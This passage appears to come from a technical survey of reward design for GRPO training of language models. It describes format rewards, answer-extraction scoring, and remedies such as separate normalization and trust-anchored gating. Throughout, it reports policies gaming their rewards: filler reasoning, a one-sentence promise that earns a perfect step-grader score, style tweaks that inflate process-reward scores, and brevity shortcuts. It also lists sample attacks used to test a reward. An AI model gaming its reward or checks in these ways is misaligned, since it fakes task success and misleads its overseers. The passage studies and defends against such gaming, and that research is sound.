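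The fall from 58.3% to 48.5% is 13 problems out of 132. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so chance could account for the fall. Twelve of the 13 problems were easy, although we might expect a model that avoided complex reasoning to lose more of the hard ones. The model trained at 0.5 also did better than the one trained with no format reward. A larger format weight weakens the signal for correctness, as the first column of advantages shows, and this could slow learning without any gaming.

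Evidence from the programs themselves would be more convincing. If the model was gaming the reward, a higher weight should produce more programs that run, but a smaller share of them should be correct, and the wrong ones should look like shortcuts, such as printing a plausible number.

*MEM1* (2025) explains a similar decline differently. Its agent, which searches for answers to questions, scored 0.466 against the reference answers when wrong tags were penalized, and 0.709 when the reward depended only on the outcome. The format reward made training converge faster and responses shorter, but the researchers suggest that it kept the agent from exploring better ways to reason.

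### Why accuracy needs two scores

*Strict extraction* accepts an answer only in the required place, while *flexible extraction* also looks elsewhere, often by taking the last number in the response. A strict score depends on both solving the problem and following the layout, so a change in either ability can look like a change in the other.

Ghosh and colleagues describe an untrained model that correctly worked out that Janet earns $18, but wrote its final answer as "1}", which the program read as 1. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with three rewards scored 58.5% on GSM8K under strict extraction, while one trained with a larger set scored 66.0%. Under flexible extraction they scored 67.7% and 67.3%, so the gap under strict extraction came from their tags.

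In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training appeared to lower a legal reasoning model's accuracy from 50.0% to 7.2%. The share of responses with an answer in the required form had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole loss. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. That figure rests on only about 35 answers, and a smaller test found the opposite, so it is unclear whether the model's legal ability survived. Its responses had also grown to the token limit, which may have cut off their final answers.

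Strict extraction can exaggerate gains as well as losses. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. On one set of science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but 9.8 points when answers stated in the text of the same responses also counted. Before training, the model had often written the right letter without a box.

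Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain disappeared in this way, or 77% when language models read the responses instead. But the problem isn't universal. Almost none of the gain disappeared for a 32-billion-parameter pair, and in mathematics the smaller models already boxed nearly all their readable answers before training.

Flexible extraction can also pick the wrong answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies three extraction rules to the same set of responses. A strict rule that looked for a marker before the answer found 1,159 correct answers, and taking the last number found 1,192. A looser search for answer-like patterns found only 720, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that the last number may also be an unrelated figure, extracted in place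 of a correct answer given earlier.

Researchers can learn more by reporting both scores and the rate of format compliance. If strict accuracy rises and flexible accuracy doesn't, the model has probably learned the layout. If both fall while compliance rises, the model has probably become worse at the task. The testbed's last-number score and compliance suggest that its format-only run followed this second pattern. When the two scores disagree, someone has to read a sample of the responses.

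### The most faithful measure as a reward

The testbed's researcher also asked which extraction rule works best as a training reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 first read 500 responses and identified the final answer in each. It had agreed with the researcher's labels on 48 of 50 responses, and the researcher had mislabeled the other two. In the results below, precision is the share of responses the rule marked correct that were correct, recall is the share of correct responses that the rule marked correct, and F1 combines the two.

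| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer appears anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Number inside the answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 |

The researcher then trained a separate model with each rule as its only reward and tested all three in two ways.

| Training reward | Greedy decoding, scored by Claude | Random sampling, scored by last number |
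|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Correct answer appears anywhere | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number inside the answer tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The last-number rule was the most faithful measure but gave the worst result under greedy decoding. The model trained on it still showed its working, and most of its new errors were small arithmetic mistakes. The researcher suggests that GRPO, which learns from random samples, improved the model's typical response but didn't keep its single most likely response from getting worse.

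This is weak evidence that faithful measures make bad rewards. The gap between the trained and untrained models is seven problems out of 50, from one run. Under random sampling, the trained model improved and came second.

The result for the tag rule is easier to explain. The rule scored poorly as a measure because the untrained model often left out the tags, but training on the rule teaches the model to include them. Compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890, and the model's score under the rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270. If tagged answers had stayed equally accurate, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to 0.213, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

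A strict correctness reward already rewards format, because a correct answer in the wrong place earns nothing. In *Video-ToC* (2026), a video model trained this way followed the required format in every test response. Adding a separate format reward changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 points on each of three tests, so the researchers left it out.

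## Checking that well-formed reasoning has content

A simple tag check gives full credit to a response whose only reasoning is "Let me think about this carefully". Designers can make such filler less likely to pass by requiring something specific inside the tags, or examine a trained model's reasoning for signs of padding. In both cases, a program has to distinguish reasoning from filler without understanding the text.

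### Early shortcuts

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Logic-RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The reward covered both the answer and a layout with separate thinking and answer sections. While the layout rules were loose, the model found many ways around them:

- It skipped the thinking section, or put its reasoning in the answer section.
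- It filled the thinking section by restating the question or writing a placeholder such as "thinking process here".
- It guessed repeatedly without working anything out.
- It added nonsense to the answer, or went back to thinking after answering.

Xie and colleagues tightened the rules as they found these shortcuts. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the answer had to be easy to extract, and the thinking section had to contain genuine reasoning. A program that recognizes genuine reasoning is much harder to write than one that checks tags.

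The simplest substitute for checking content is a minimum length. *TwiSTAR* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain its reasoning before recommending a product. One part of the reward is +1 if the thinking section has at least 20 characters and −1 otherwise. "Let me think about this carefully" has 33 characters, so it would pass, and a model could meet a higher minimum by adding more filler.

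### Attacking a reward before training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used a test of content instead. They had finetuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek, and it did so 98% of the time. But the model omitted the required answer line in 24% of its responses and put its answer inside the reasoning in 3.5%. They used GRPO to fix these faults.

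A policy can learn to exploit a bug in its reward, and fixing the bug later doesn't undo that learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore tested the reward with 28 attacks before training. The attacks included responses with only an answer line, responses in fluent Greek with no calculation, and similar filler at ten times the length. Others listed many numbers so that the scoring program might pick the right one, or hid English reasoning in a code block.

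The tests exposed three exploits in the draft reward. In one of them, a fluent trace with no computation received full marks.

Because of that discovery, the reasoning must now contain an intermediate value that doesn't just restate the answer. A response without one gets no credit for its layout or language. This quality gate checks the reasoning instead of the final answer. The table applies three tests to invented examples of reasoning about the Janet's ducks problem, where the answer is $18. It assumes that any number other than the answer counts as an intermediate value.

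| Text inside the thinking tags | Tags present | At least 20 characters | Intermediate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Let me think about this carefully | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The answer is clearly 18 dollars | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 16 − 7 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Janet has 5 ducks, so she earns 18 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row shows how a model could pass by inventing a number. A stricter check could require the value to come from a calculation, but a model could invent a calculation too. Requiring an intermediate value also suits only some problems. All the training problems had numerical answers, and a proof or a one-step sum may have no intermediate value.

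Testing a reward in advance can't catch every fault. In a pilot run, the program that calculated the reward never received the instruction it was supposed to check, so one component was always zero, and no error message appeared. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed the software to check that the instructions arrived. They also saved every training response with its component scores, so that they could trace a suspicious score back to the response that received it.

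### Results of the Greek training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained four copies of the model on the same 2,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Three copies used versions of the new reward, and the fourth received random rewards.

| Reward | No answer line | Answer inside the reasoning | Reasoning in Greek | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 24.1% | 3.53% | 97.98% | 73.7 |
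| Random | 22.1% | 3.61% | 98.06% | 74.0 |
| Correctness, format and finishing within the token limit | 2.5% | 0.00% | 98.22% | 77.2 |
| The same, plus matching the question's language | 5.6% | 0.04% | 98.02% | 77.2 |
| The same, plus obeying instructions about language | 2.8% | 0.02% | 98.27% | 77.0 |

The comparison with random rewards matters because Qwen models sometimes improve no matter what the reward is. Here the random rewards changed little, so the large drop in layout faults came from the designed rewards.

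Accuracy didn't collapse, as it had under format-only training in the small-model testbed, but this reward also gave credit for correct answers. The benchmark score rose by about 3.5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't claim this as an improvement, because three of their earlier finetuning runs that differed only in random seed had scores up to 7.7 points apart.

The results don't show how much the intermediate-value requirement contributed, because all three designed rewards included it. They also don't show how much of the reasoning was useful. The language measure counts Greek letters, so fluent Greek filler would score as well as a real solution. Nobody read the reasoning except to label the language of sentences in a small sample.

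### Auditing a model for padding

A researcher can also look for filler after training. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, a language model wrote 50 reward functions. The researchers combined each one with three fixed rewards for tags and correct answers to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. They then ranked the functions by how well the trained models did.

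Three of the top five functions measured structural features of the thinking section without checking the answer. The highest-ranked one simply counts lines:

```
if there is no thinking section:  reward = -1
count the lines that are not blank
if there are 3 or more:           reward = 3
if there are 2:                   reward = 2
if there is 1:                    reward = 1
if there are none:                reward = -1
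```

Three lines of filler would therefore earn 3 points, as many as the fixed rewards give for an exactly correct answer. The researchers checked the responses of the model trained with this function to all 1,319 test problems to see whether it had learned to pad its reasoning.

| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines in the thinking section | 6.47 | 5.51 |
| Share of lines with an arithmetic step | 0.63 | 0.51 |

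Half the responses had at least six lines, and more than half of all lines contained arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest the model is simply writing three lines of filler and then guessing, but they acknowledge that subtler exploits remain possible.

They argue that padding with empty lines would have made correct and incorrect responses look alike, or reversed the difference between them. But the function ignores blank lines, so empty padding could never have earned any reward. It also stops adding reward after three lines, so it gave the model no incentive to write a fourth. The realistic exploit would be a few short lines of text that looked like reasoning.

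Multiplying the two rows of the table gives a rough estimate of how many lines contained arithmetic. Correct responses had about 4.1 lines with arithmetic and 2.4 without, while incorrect ones had about 2.8 and 2.7. The extra lines in correct responses were mostly calculations. The lines without arithmetic could be useful explanation or filler, and a line such as "7 + 0 = 7" would count as arithmetic although it contributes nothing.

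A comparison with a model trained on the fixed rewards alone would be more informative. The line reward is the same for correct and incorrect responses, so it could have added filler to both without removing the difference between them. If it did, the model trained with it should write more lines without arithmetic than the model trained without it.

The accuracy scores suggest the line reward was useful. The model trained with it answered 64.9% of the test problems correctly, compared with 43.8% for the model trained with the fixed rewards alone. Both figures use strict extraction, so some of the gain may come from better use of the tags.

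### Rewording the reasoning

Counting lines or numbers can't show whether the steps make sense. A *process reward model* is trained to score the individual steps of a solution, so it should be better at detecting empty reasoning. But a policy can learn to exploit it too, by writing steps that sound right.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using only the score from Skywork, a process reward model. Skywork scored the reasoning steps, so tags played no part in the reward. On the training problems, which came from the 2024 AIME competition, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never rose above 3–4%.

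To find out what had raised the score, researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. If the score was due to the mathematics, rewording the solutions should not have changed it.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

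Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 0.43$$

Rewording might lower any solution's score, but the effect on ordinary solutions seems small. In a separate test with a larger version of the same grader, rewording lowered their average score by only 0.02. Subtracting that amount would reduce the share due to style from 43% to 38%. Rewording the untrained model's solutions and scoring them with the smaller grader would have given a more direct comparison.

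Tiwari and colleagues call the part of the gain that remained after rewording the content component, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning. Accuracy hardly improved, so much of this part probably came from features that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of steps. The researchers describe the model's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

These results also show why testing a grader on fixed examples isn't enough. Changes of style seemed to have almost no effect on the larger grader when Tiwari and colleagues tested it on ordinary solutions. During training, however, the policy could keep adjusting its style until it affected the smaller grader. Similarly, the Greek reward was tested with 28 attacks before training but had to score 16,000 responses during it.

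Another grader, trained to find the first wrong step, failed in a simpler way. A solution's reward was the score of its worst step. The policy learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero.

The rewording test would probably miss this failure, because a reworded promise still contains no errors. The intermediate-value requirement would catch it, but it would pass most of the elaborate, flawed solutions written for the Skywork grader, since they contain many numbers.

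### The cost of strict rules

A strict rule can penalize good reasoning along with filler. The search over reward functions produced three clear examples, and each left the model far less accurate than the fixed rewards alone did.

| Added reward | Accuracy | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rewards only) | 43.8% | – |
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of thinking, less for longer thinking | 3.0% | Write almost nothing, then give an arbitrary number |
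| −1 if the correct answer appears in the thinking section, +1 otherwise | 5.5% | Avoid the correct number, then guess |
| +3 for 100 to 400 characters of thinking, −1 otherwise | 9.4% | Stop before finishing the working |

The rule against writing the answer in the thinking section and the intermediate-value requirement are both meant to stop a model from stating the answer in place of reasoning. But normal working usually ends with the answer, so banning the answer penalizes complete solutions. The Greek reward allows the answer to appear as long as another value appears too.

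The fixed rewards made this problem worse by giving 0.9 points for an answer within 10% of the correct one. A response with full working and the right answer earned 3 points for correctness and lost 1 for showing the answer in its thinking, for a total of 2.0. A near miss that never mentioned the correct number earned 0.9 + 1, or 1.9. Solving the problem properly therefore earned only 0.1 more than getting close. A response could earn the highest total, 4.0, by stopping its working one step early and then giving the right answer, but the policy didn't learn to do this.

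The researchers attribute all three failures to strong penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct. That explanation doesn't fit the brevity reward very well, because that reward added a bonus only for correct answers and still produced the worst result. They also suggest that the model learned to be brief before it learned to solve the problems, which fits better.

A reward rule can also be too strict for a model's token limit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave no correctness credit to a response that ran out of tokens, even if it contained the right number. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 90% of responses, and the model could improve its reward only through layout and finishing within the limit. They raised the limit to 1,536 tokens.

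Rules about the text after an answer carry a similar risk. For example, a limit of 70 characters would block irrelevant remarks like those that the word-sequence reward encouraged in mathematics. But it would also reject a correct solution that ended with the 72-character sentence "So Janet makes $18 every day at the farmers' market by selling her eggs."

Removing the format reward can also harm training. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mixture of prompts that asked for different layouts. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving for more than 2,000 steps with format rewards. Without them, it mostly ignored the requested layouts, and its training collapsed after about 1,500 steps.

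The format rewards that worked were simple. For most tagged layouts, the program gave partial credit for each required tag that appeared exactly once. It didn't check the tags' order, which the model learned anyway. This taught the layout but left the content unchecked. One prompt asked the model to verify its solution in a separate section, and a quarter of the format credit depended on opening that section with "Let's verify step by step", whether or not any verification followed.

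## Adding reward components together, and how the easy ones come to dominate

Most of the rewards in these experiments are sums. A program scores correctness, format and perhaps length or uniqueness, and GRPO compares the totals. A policy can raise its total by mastering whichever component is easiest, even if that component matters least. The two main remedies researchers have tried are rescaling each component before adding it and counting minor components only when the main one is satisfied.

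### What a total leaves out

Suppose a policy gives two responses to a question, and each response can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. GRPO adds up each response's points, subtracts the pair's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals.

| Totals in the pair | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1, +1 |
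| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1, +1 |

A response that satisfies both components gets the same advantage over a complete failure as a response that satisfies only one. Liu and colleagues use this example in *GDPO*. Their advantages are ±0.71 because they calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, but the values are also the same for all three pairs.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between rewards. Skipping the division restores it, giving advantages of ±0.5 for the first pair and ±1 for the second. Adding the components also hides which one earned the reward, so a correct response without tags and a wrong response with tags both total 1. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that after adding, a response's advantage depends on its components only through their weighted sum. This is harmless if the weights match what the designer wants, but equal weights make tags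 worth as much as a correct answer.

A component's influence also depends on how much it varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that when components are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one component and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that component's standard deviation and $K$ is the number of components. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the update mostly ignores the first component.

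They found the same imbalance when training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its published translations paraphrases the original in English and has a readability score of 0.99.

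### Normalizing each component separately

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It normalizes each component within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \bar r_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is response $i$'s score on component $k$, and $w_k$ is that component's weight. In the pair with totals 0 and 1, the responses tie on one component, which contributes nothing, so the advantages are still ±1. In the pair with totals 0 and 2, both components contribute ±1, so the advantages are ±2. GDPO then normalizes the advantages across the whole training batch, which rescales them all by the same factor and keeps the two-to-one ratio.

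Ichihara and colleagues had introduced the same separate normalization four months earlier, but without the batch step. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without that step. In the translation test, separate normalization kept the Llama model writing Japanese. GPT-4o-mini rated its translations better than the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

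Normalizing each component separately doesn't restore every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each total 1, two by satisfying one component and the third by satisfying the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because their normalized scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on one component and exactly the opposite on the other. Liu and colleagues say the advantages would be nonzero.

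### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question, and repeated each run five times. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
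|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but the gains were modest, especially for the larger model's format.

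The runs that didn't divide by the group's standard deviation learned to call tools but never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward can vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1. Format therefore has little effect on an unnormalized total. Dividing by the standard deviation lets format differences produce full-sized advantages whenever the responses in a group tie on correctness.

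Format was therefore not the easy component in this task. *SAW* (2026) also trained a model on the same task with summed rewards, and correctness leveled off quickly while format was still changing. Which component is easy depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

Other comparisons of separate normalization have had mixed results. In *Two is better than one* (2026), separate normalization kept a small model's accuracy near its peak, while accuracy under a summed reward peaked early and then declined. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models of four sizes with seven reward components. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. *What Broke & Why* lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in its author's runs, and recommends rewarding minor components only when the answer is correct.

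### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues tested that kind of quality gate in mathematics. Their models could earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell.

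With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
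| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The gate let the model write longer answers to hard problems, and AIME accuracy rose under both methods. Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model on AIME, and its lead of 2.3 points amounts to less than one problem out of 30. Under GRPO, the gate didn't improve average accuracy.

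### How adding rewards causes drift

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues explain why a policy may abandon correctness even when the reward includes it. They start from Skalse and colleagues' hackable pairs. Formally, if $J(\pi)$ is a policy's average measured reward and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward, the two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies that contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

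$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

Two policies can meet this definition even if training never reaches either of them, so Li, Woo and colleagues add a stricter one. *Multi-reward hacking* occurs when every policy that maximizes the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward.

The paper analyzes a simple model with two rewards, which we can take to be correctness and brevity. The policy can make a real attempt, take a shortcut, or write something that earns nothing. With probability $\eta$, the attempt and the shortcut are both short and correct. Otherwise, the shortcut is short but wrong, while the attempt is long and has probability $\rho$ of being correct. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

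| | Shortcut | Real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 10% | 91% |
| Chance of being short | 100% | 10% |
| Average of correctness + brevity | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The shortcut earns more because it always gets the brevity point, while the attempt sometimes earns nothing. In general, the shortcut's lead is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is positive unless attempts always succeed or the two options are equivalent.

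Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update moves the policy to the shortcut from any starting point. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably and gives credit for either one alone. In one calculation, the policy began with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts. Attempts became more common at first, and then shortcuts took over, so early gains in accuracy don't rule out a later collapse.

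A smaller weight on brevity helps only on some problems. With weights $w_P$ for correctness and $w_A$ for brevity, the shortcut's lead becomes $(1-\eta)(w_A - \rho\,w_P)$. If $w_P = 0.9$ and $w_A = 0.1$, the shortcut still earns more on problems where $\rho$ is below 1/9. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out the weight in groups with no correct answer, as it did for DIVER's bonus.

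### Trust-anchored gating

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), chooses one component as the *anchor* and pays for the others only when a response satisfies it. With one other component, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{anchor}} \times \frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{other}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

The experiments mostly used $\lambda = 1$. A wrong answer then earns 0 whether or not it is short, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example above, the shortcut would average 0.10 and the real attempt 0.51.

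TAG chooses the anchor by experiment:

1. Train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps.
2. Have each copy write responses, and measure how unlikely the original model would have been to write them. The measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence per token.
3. Choose the component whose copy moved least, discard all the copies, and start the real training from the original model.

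The reasoning is that the original model very rarely takes a shortcut such as always giving the same answer, so a component that rewards the shortcut should move the model a long way. In the tests, the other components moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, and TAG selected correctness every time.

Li, Woo and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming, pairing a correctness reward with four synthetic ones. In mathematics, one rewarded responses under 200 tokens and another rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. In programming, one rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds and another rewarded programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table gives pass@4 for Qwen3-4B.

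| Training reward | Brief answer | Negative answer | Fast program | Program that exits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Both rewards added | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Both normalized separately | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The failures are easy to recognize in the responses. With the brevity reward added, the average mathematics response shrank to nine tokens, just a boxed guess. With the reward for negative answers, every final answer became negative.

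Normalizing the rewards separately failed about as badly as adding them, although it had stopped the model from drifting into English in translation. Abandoning Japanese always lowers a graded accuracy score, whereas guessing barely lowers accuracy on a problem that the model rarely solves. The researchers tested the method of Ichihara and colleagues, not GDPO, but GDPO's batch step multiplies every advantage by the same factor, so it wouldn't change which responses training favors.

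Reducing the weight on the extra reward was unreliable. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers was safe for Qwen3-4B, but it led the 1.7-billion-parameter model to give negative answers almost every time. Rewarding only responses that met both criteria also failed. In the brevity test, long correct solutions received no reward under this rule, and the models again learned to guess.

TAG also worked on larger models and other model families. With the reward for negative answers, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 71.1% of problems correctly under TAG, compared with 4.4% when the reward components were added together.

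### What the gate costs

Two probes add about 15% to the number of sampled responses, because each one ran for 300 steps with a batch size of 32, compared with 500 steps and a batch size of 256 in the main run.

Brevity also reduced accuracy. TAG shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 44% compared with correctness-only training, and pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. The drop was larger for Llama models, whose single-try accuracy fell from 76.6% to 65.7% at 3 billion parameters and to 62.7% at 8 billion.

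The gate doesn't stop a rewarded habit from spreading to problems where it fails. After TAG training, 39% of the smaller Qwen model's responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. Those responses received no reward, but the model had learned to be brief on other problems and apparently did the same on these.

### If the anchor is flawed

TAG works as intended only if the anchor is the component that measures what the designer cares about most, which was correctness in all these tests. The selection procedure picks the component that moves the model least, which Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge may not agree with the true reward. They also assume that at least one component has no rare shortcut to exploit.

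A format reward could be selected as the anchor by mistake. Xin and colleagues' main mathematics model boxed its answers properly 87% of the time before training, so a short run on format alone might hardly change it. Format would then become the anchor, and a wrong answer in a box would earn 0.5. Li, Woo and colleagues didn't test a format reward. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most can name it as the anchor and skip the probes.

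A flawed correctness check is harder to fix, because every other reward depends on it. In the physics problem whose answer appeared in the question, an invalid short proof would earn 1, while a valid long one would earn 0.5. If the check instead misses a correct answer because it is outside the required tags, the response loses its credit for everything else too.

### One reworded answer

Neither remedy separates real differences from superficial ones. Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong answers, and seven of the eight score 0.40 on a uniqueness measure. The other is a wrong answer with a few words changed, which raises its score to 0.42. The table shows the advantages when correctness and uniqueness have equal weight.

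| Method | Each correct answer | Each plain wrong answer | Reworded wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize | +1.00 | −1.01 | −0.97 |
| Normalize separately, then add | +0.62 | −1.38 | +1.65 |
| Normalize separately, uniqueness paid only if correct | +2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

With separate normalization, the reworded wrong answer gets the largest advantage in the group. A uniqueness score of 0.4001 would give the same result. Separate normalization can cause this problem in any group, while summed rewards cause it only when the other components are tied, a case that *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) works out in detail.

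*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small spread also amplifies random noise in the update, so the difference need not come from gaming. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to stabilize components that barely vary. That works if the constant is large compared with the spread. In this group the standard deviation of uniqueness is about 0.007, so a constant of 0.0001 would change almost nothing.

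Separate normalization also can't fix the bias that Gao and colleagues found, because the distance between responses would still cancel out in groups of two.

A correctness gate stops the wrong answer from benefiting from the uniqueness reward, as the last row shows, but a correct answer can still benefit. If all eight answers were correct and one was reworded, the uniqueness scores alone would set the advantages, and only the reworded answer would become more likely. This would happen under DIVER's gate, and under TAG with correctness as its anchor. *DSDR* (2026), which gives a diversity bonus only to correct answers, presents the signal from all-correct groups as a benefit, since these groups would otherwise provide no training signal. That is true if the bonus measures differences in method, but here it would reinforce a change of wording. ExTra, the method of Hu, Jia and colleagues, limits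 this effect by adding its bonus after normalization.
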